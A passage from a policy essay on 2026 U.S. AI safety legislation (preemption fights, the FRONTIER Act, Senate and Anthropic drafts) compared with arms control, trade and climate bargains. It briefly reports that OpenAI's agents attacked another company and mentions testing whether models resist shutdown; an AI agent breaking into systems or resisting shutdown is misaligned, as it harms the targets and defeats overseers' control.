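Other opponents wanted different things. Radio Free's *130 groups ask Congress to reject AI preemption bill* (2026) lists the service workers' union SEIU, Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity among the signatories of another letter. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which does focus on safety, praised the draft for addressing loss of control but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

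The industry was divided too. NetChoice, a trade group, broadly supported the draft and liked its workforce provisions, but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

### Leicht on the cost of an alliance

Anton Leicht, who had argued against building a mass movement for AI safety, thought ARI had made a mistake. In *The Flood*, he objected that its campaign did not mention the draft's benefits for safety. He traced this to two decisions by safety groups. They had decided to try to defeat early deals because they believed the terms on offer would improve with time. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that beat the 2025 moratorium, and most of its members would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

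Members of an alliance can oppose something together if they agree only that it is bad, but to negotiate they also have to agree on what they would give up, and a union and a biosecurity researcher will give up different things. Leicht worried that the movement's obligations would lead its champions to act like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

Leicht was less concerned about this draft than about the next politician who considers an unusual compromise. For example, a Republican who wants strict testing for pathogens but dislikes regulation of copyright and employment might, after watching Trahan's experience, expect attack advertisements from groups that share their main concern. He therefore wants many more safety organisations, with different politics and donors, so that the safety part of an AI bill can survive while the parties fight over the rest.

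Leicht admits that he liked the draft, that ARI's choices were not unreasonable and that the bill was probably never going to pass. The law firm ArentFox Schiff also reported, in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, that many observers expected it to fail. ARI could add that a safety group that abandoned its allies over preemption might have no allies the next time Congress proposed a moratorium. Under Leicht's plan, some organisations would stay in the old alliance while others bargained, but the allies might not care much about the distinction.

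### A narrower House bill and a stronger Senate one

On July 23, a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the text for one part of their draft. The bill covers audits, transparency and catastrophic risk, so the sponsors had separated the safety rules from the larger package within two months. They still wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the bill was in House committees in September.

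By then attention had moved to the Senate, where Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), theirs was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

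### Anthropic's threshold of fifty people

Anthropic had published its own proposals in June as two separate frameworks. One covered advanced AI and the other covered displaced workers, the distribution of capital and the social safety net, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October it circulated a draft bill based on the advanced AI framework.

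Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) summarises the details Politico obtained about Anthropic's draft bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that the injuries must be severe and that a judge in Washington would order the halt.

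The numbers come from state law. Anthropic (2026) had recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. But the threshold in SB 53 determines which dangers a company must plan for, while in the draft bill it would determine when the government may stop a model. The draft bill's imminence requirement makes its test much harder to meet. If testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the possible death toll would be far above 50, but a company could argue that nothing was imminent until someone with a laboratory started asking the model for help.

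Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives two reasons for careful limits on government power to block AI models: preventing overreach and protecting innovation. The first is serious, because an official who could halt a model on vague grounds could use the threat against a company that had annoyed the president. There is also a good reason not to count job loss as grounds for blocking a model. Almost any very capable model might displace workers, so a power to block models for that reason would cover nearly all of them.

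Neither reason explains why the danger must be imminent, since a judge could require strong evidence of a danger still months away. Critics cited in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) argue that the threshold itself lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life. The complaint is partly unfair, because a threshold for emergency orders does not make smaller harms lawful. The complaint is much stronger if the same act overrides the state laws that deal with those harms.

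### Job losses and loss of control in one programme

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers would have to take part before deploying advanced systems. The programme would gather evidence on loss of control and weaponisation, and also on the erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets.

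Two months later Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. This looks like a better way to learn about job losses than laboratory tests, which can show whether a model resists shutdown but not how many firms will buy it and lay off their bookkeepers. Senator Blackburn's draft includes versions of both testing and layoff reporting, and keeps the evidence from each in separate departments.

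Both bills and the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

### What the alliances changed

The clearest gain from joining forces came in 2025, when a broad group of opponents defeated the moratorium. As written, it would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, and most of the state's rules on automated management. It is uncertain whether a narrower group would also have defeated it.

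Leicht asks how many potential supporters the campaign against Trahan scared away in 2026. Nobody can count them, but all six members who released the June draft went on to introduce the FRONTIER Act in July, and no new member joined them at its introduction (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

ARI apparently gambled on getting better terms, and on paper this has gone fairly well. The Senate draft would let the government block a model, a power that Anthropic said in a June essay went beyond existing proposals in Congress. But in the meantime OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which probably did more to change senators' minds than advertisements in Massachusetts. The draft would also still override state laws, so ARI has not won its main demand.

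Adding help for workers did not win over all of organised labour. SEIU opposed the June draft even though it included rules on layoff notices, presumably because the union cared more about states' freedom to pass stronger laws. This is weak evidence against packages in general, since notices and research are a small offer. A fund for displaced workers might have changed the union's position.

The delay has probably reduced safety only slightly so far. The June draft would have given developers a year after enactment to arrange their first audit, so even if it had passed immediately, OpenAI would not have needed an audit before the July break-in. Illinois has meanwhile enacted its own requirement for outside audits, which the draft would have replaced.

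## Arms control, trade and climate policy as comparisons

Trading audits for preemption is an ordinary political bargain. AI laws are too new to show how well such bargains last, but negotiators in arms control, trade and climate policy have been combining and separating issues for decades.

### When an extra issue makes room for a deal

Negotiating two issues together, known as issue linkage, can produce a deal when separate negotiations would fail. Suppose country A wants to inspect large training runs in country B, and B wants to buy A's advanced chips. The invented numbers below show what each country would gain or lose compared with no deal.

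| Deal | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | +5 | −2 |
| Chip sales alone | −3 | +6 |
| Inspections and chip sales | +2 | +4 |
| Both, plus labour standards in B | +3 | −1 |

B would refuse the inspections alone and A would refuse the chip sales alone, but they would accept both together because each values what it gets more than what it gives up. With labour standards added, B would rather have no deal. A could give B 2 units to accept them, but that would leave A with only 1, so A is better off dropping the standards.

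Sebenius (1983) argued in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding issues and removing them can each create or destroy room for agreement, and that complexity and unforeseen connections can upset the calculation. Linking issues can also be a threat. If B already buys A's chips, A could threaten to stop selling them unless B accepts inspections. B might sign, but it would have a reason to find another supplier. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought most well-publicised linkages of their time were attempts to extend power in this way, and set out the case for linkage that benefits both sides.

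Governments also have to satisfy people at home. Adding an issue brings in groups that had no interest in the original one, and some of them will oppose the agreement. A country's chip makers might ignore a treaty on inspections until it affected their exports. But new supporters can also outweigh the original opponents. Davis argued in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) that broader negotiations helped governments overcome domestic resistance to freer trade in farm products.

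The ability to refuse a linkage sometimes matters more than the ability to make one. President Richard Nixon got Japan to restrict its textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since World War II, but he refused to link textiles to security in talks with Taiwan. Musgrave (2010) concluded in *Entangling Alliances* that a leader's independence may be most valuable for keeping issues apart.

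The best statistical evidence is in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012), which compared successful and failed negotiations over European alliances between 1860 and 1945. Offers to link trade to the alliance substantially raised the chance of agreement. But governments chose when to make these offers, and countries seeking an alliance may be easier to satisfy than rivals trying to restrain each other. Requiring countries to negotiate issues together is riskier than allowing them to. In the model of trade and pollution in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), the effect of such a requirement varies from case to case.

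### A test ban without the hard part

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 succeeded because negotiators dropped issues from the deal. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. The Americans insisted on inspecting suspicious sites, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections a year as spying, while an American negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. By July 1963 Khrushchev would accept none.

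The negotiators therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, and they agreed after 12 days of talks, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviets also gave up their demand that the treaty depend on a non-aggression pact. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, played down the issue of nuclear weapons spreading to other countries when Khrushchev showed no interest in it.

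This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that enemies can cooperate on survival without settling their other disputes. But pollution was also a motive. Higuchi, in *Political Fallout*, describes how radioactive contamination of milk, rice and fish turned an arms control proposal into a measure against pollution as well. The preamble to the *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963) mentions both aims. The treaty's main demand therefore had at least two reasons behind it, one of which was a harm that parents could already worry about.

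The narrow treaty with Moscow also depended on a domestic bargain that kept the arms race going. Time reported in 1963 that the American military chiefs would support it only with four safeguards, including "comprehensive and aggressive" underground testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty eventually worked well as a pollution measure, though China and France did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. According to Higuchi, the idea that fallout was unacceptable led to international pressure on both to stop, and no country that declared itself a nuclear power after them has tested in the atmosphere. But moving the tests underground hid the harm done by the arms race from the public, and people who had mainly wanted milk free of fallout had less reason to keep campaigning. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996, but major nuclear powers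 still refuse to ratify it (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

An AI treaty could follow the 1963 test ban by capping only the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres, and leaving out work that is hard to inspect. Developers might then move dangerous research into smaller runs, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. The comparison is weaker on detection, because other countries can collect traces of an atmospheric test but cannot tell from a data centre's electricity use what its computers are training. Governments also did all the nuclear testing themselves in 1963, so they did not have to deal with investors or a billion customers, as AI companies do.

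### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined efforts to prevent nuclear catastrophe with other goals. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. The treaty also affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, calls for the sharing of nuclear technology, and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. BASIC, a British research group, describes non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament as three pillars "never meant to function independently".

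The claim is therefore false for one of the most important nuclear treaties. But that treaty tied its parts together only loosely. According to Harries's *Disarmament as Politics* (2015), India and Sweden wanted to link non-proliferation to specific steps such as a full test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that this would make a treaty impossible. Mexico's ambassador, who introduced the disarmament article, agreed that demanding specific measures would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence of a nonproliferation treaty". Sweden gave way, and India never joined. Proposals to make technology sharing compulsory also failed, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*.

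Harries thinks some commitment to disarmament was necessary because the treaty is plainly unfair, allowing five countries weapons that it forbids to everyone else. Most governments accepted a vague commitment because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than they resented the unfairness. Some also had American promises of protection, which were an additional linkage outside the treaty's text.

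The vague promise made the treaty possible but has caused trouble ever since. British officials told the West Germans that regular review conferences would let countries without nuclear weapons "hold a pistol" to the heads of those with them. Sweden's Alva Myrdal asked what would happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory, and the treaty sets no consequence. In May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The immediate dispute was about Iran, but the language on disarmament had also become weaker in successive drafts.

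Even so, the treaty has 191 parties, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls its non-proliferation record impressive, with far fewer nuclear-armed countries than analysts feared in the 1960s. Disappointment over disarmament has not so far destroyed cooperation on non-proliferation, though it may be making the treaty harder to maintain.

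Countries without frontier AI developers would probably want a similar exchange. If a treaty asked them to give up training frontier models, they could reasonably demand access to other countries' models for medicine and teaching, and some promise of restraint from the leading countries. But AI models would be harder to share safely than nuclear energy. Inspectors can measure uranium, and reactor fuel needs further processing before anyone can make a bomb from it. The same AI model might be able to tutor a student and attack a power grid, and a thief could copy it.

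Everything in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's package concerned nuclear technology, so the treaty is a good precedent for sharing the benefits of AI in return for restraint, but a much poorer one for adding rules on wages or dismissals.

### Trade deals and the workers who lose from them

Trade negotiators have dealt with jobs more directly. President Bill Clinton added side agreements on labour and the environment to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993, hoping to win over Democrats. The AFL-CIO opposed NAFTA. The House of Representatives approved it by 234 votes to 200, with only 102 Democrats in favour and 156 against. The side agreements may have won some of those 102 votes, but it is hard to know how many because Clinton also made concessions to farm interests.

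The labour agreement did little for workers. It allowed penalties only over child labour, minimum wages and workplace safety, leaving out the right to organise, and no complaint led to a penalty. NAFTA's replacement, which took effect in 2020, lets the United States act against individual Mexican factories that deny workers their rights. This time the AFL-CIO endorsed the deal, and the House approved it by 385 votes to 41. After an early complaint about a General Motors plant in Silao, the workers there voted out their old union and chose an independent one. The stronger terms seem to have won more support than the weak ones had, though a Republican president had negotiated the agreement and most Republicans would have backed it anyway.

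Since 1962 the United States has also offered retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs because of trade. Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) found that job losses from foreign competition reduced the president's vote in 2004, but less so where the government had approved more of the affected workers for aid. This suggests that compensation can reduce a political backlash, but it doesn't show that compensation gets a trade bill through Congress.

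Studies disagree about how much the aid helped workers. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that, four years later, participants still earned less than similar workers who had also lost their jobs. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, by the economist Benjamin Hyman, compared workers whose applications went to stricter and more lenient officials. It found that workers whose applications succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman's result is probably more reliable, because applications were assigned to officials almost at random, whereas people who choose retraining may differ from those who don't.

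In June 2015 the House voted on a trade bill that its leaders had arranged so that aid for workers and new negotiating powers for President Barack Obama had to pass together. Many Democrats who supported the aid voted against it to block the negotiating powers, and it lost by 302 votes to 126. Republican leaders then passed the negotiating powers separately, and Congress renewed the aid in another bill. In 2022 Congress let the aid program lapse, so new groups of workers could no longer qualify, while the trade agreements stayed in force.

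A workers' fund attached to an AI safety law could suffer either fate. Officials would also have to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff, as they once had to for imports. But a trade agreement can itself eliminate jobs, and the aid compensates the people who lose them. A law requiring tests for pathogens does not cause an employer to replace its bookkeepers, and may even delay their replacement. The bookkeepers are right to want help, but they have little reason to block the safety law until they get it.

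### Carbon prices and clean-energy packages

A carbon price is close to a single-issue climate policy. It charges people for emissions and lets them decide how to reduce them. Washington State's voters have rejected both a plain version and a broader package. In 2016, 59% voted against a carbon tax that would have returned the money mainly through cuts in other taxes. Some environmental and labour groups had refused to support it, partly because it included no new investment. In 2018, a broad coalition proposed a carbon fee that would fund clean energy and help for affected communities and workers. Oil companies led a campaign of about $31 million against it, and 57% voted no.

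The package did only slightly better, but in a different election and against much better-funded opposition. The state's legislature nevertheless passed a cap on emissions in 2021, with the proceeds going to investment, and 62% of voters chose to keep it in 2024. Voters may have been more willing to defend spending they could see than to approve spending they had only been promised.

The federal Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 relied on subsidies. Early estimates put its spending on energy and climate at around $370 billion, and it also covered drug prices, health insurance and corporate taxes. Many clean-energy projects could get a tax credit five times as large if they met standards for wages and apprenticeships. No Republican in Congress voted for the act, but Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so they could design the package to keep the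 support of their own members.

Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped that factories in Republican districts would protect it, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal all of its energy tax credits. In July 2025 Congress ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, but kept those for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture, with new restrictions. Only two House Republicans voted against the bill. Jobs in Republican districts may have saved parts of the law, but party loyalty mattered more in the final vote.

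Narrower climate laws have not been safer from reversal. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after it began, and Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in 2025 even though most households received rebates. Opponents could easily blame both charges for high prices.

American climate policy seems to have lost bipartisan support before it was joined to other causes, so it is a weak example for the safety advocates who cite it as a warning against joining them. In 2008 both major presidential candidates supported a cap on emissions with tradable permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009 with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it. The bill was mainly about energy and emissions, and fossil fuel companies and conservative groups fought it as a tax on energy. Hundreds of politicians signed a pledge against climate taxes. The much broader Green New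 Deal came a decade later.

Even that package did not start out partisan among voters. Abel Gustafson and colleagues (2019) found that nearly two thirds of Republican voters supported a description of it in December 2018, when few had heard of it. Their support had fallen sharply by April 2019, especially among those who often watched Fox News. The description left out the plan's Democratic sponsors and its more controversial parts, so bundling may still have helped its opponents. Organised opposition is harder to separate from costs, because the companies with the most to lose funded much of it.

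Like fossil fuel companies, AI developers have opposed regulation, even a narrow bill such as SB 1047. But safety tests cost voters little directly, so opponents would find it harder to attack the tests as a tax. However, a testing law creates fewer companies that will lobby to keep it than climate subsidies do. Licensed auditors would have a reason to defend the law, but if AI developers paid them, they would also have a reason to keep the audits easy.
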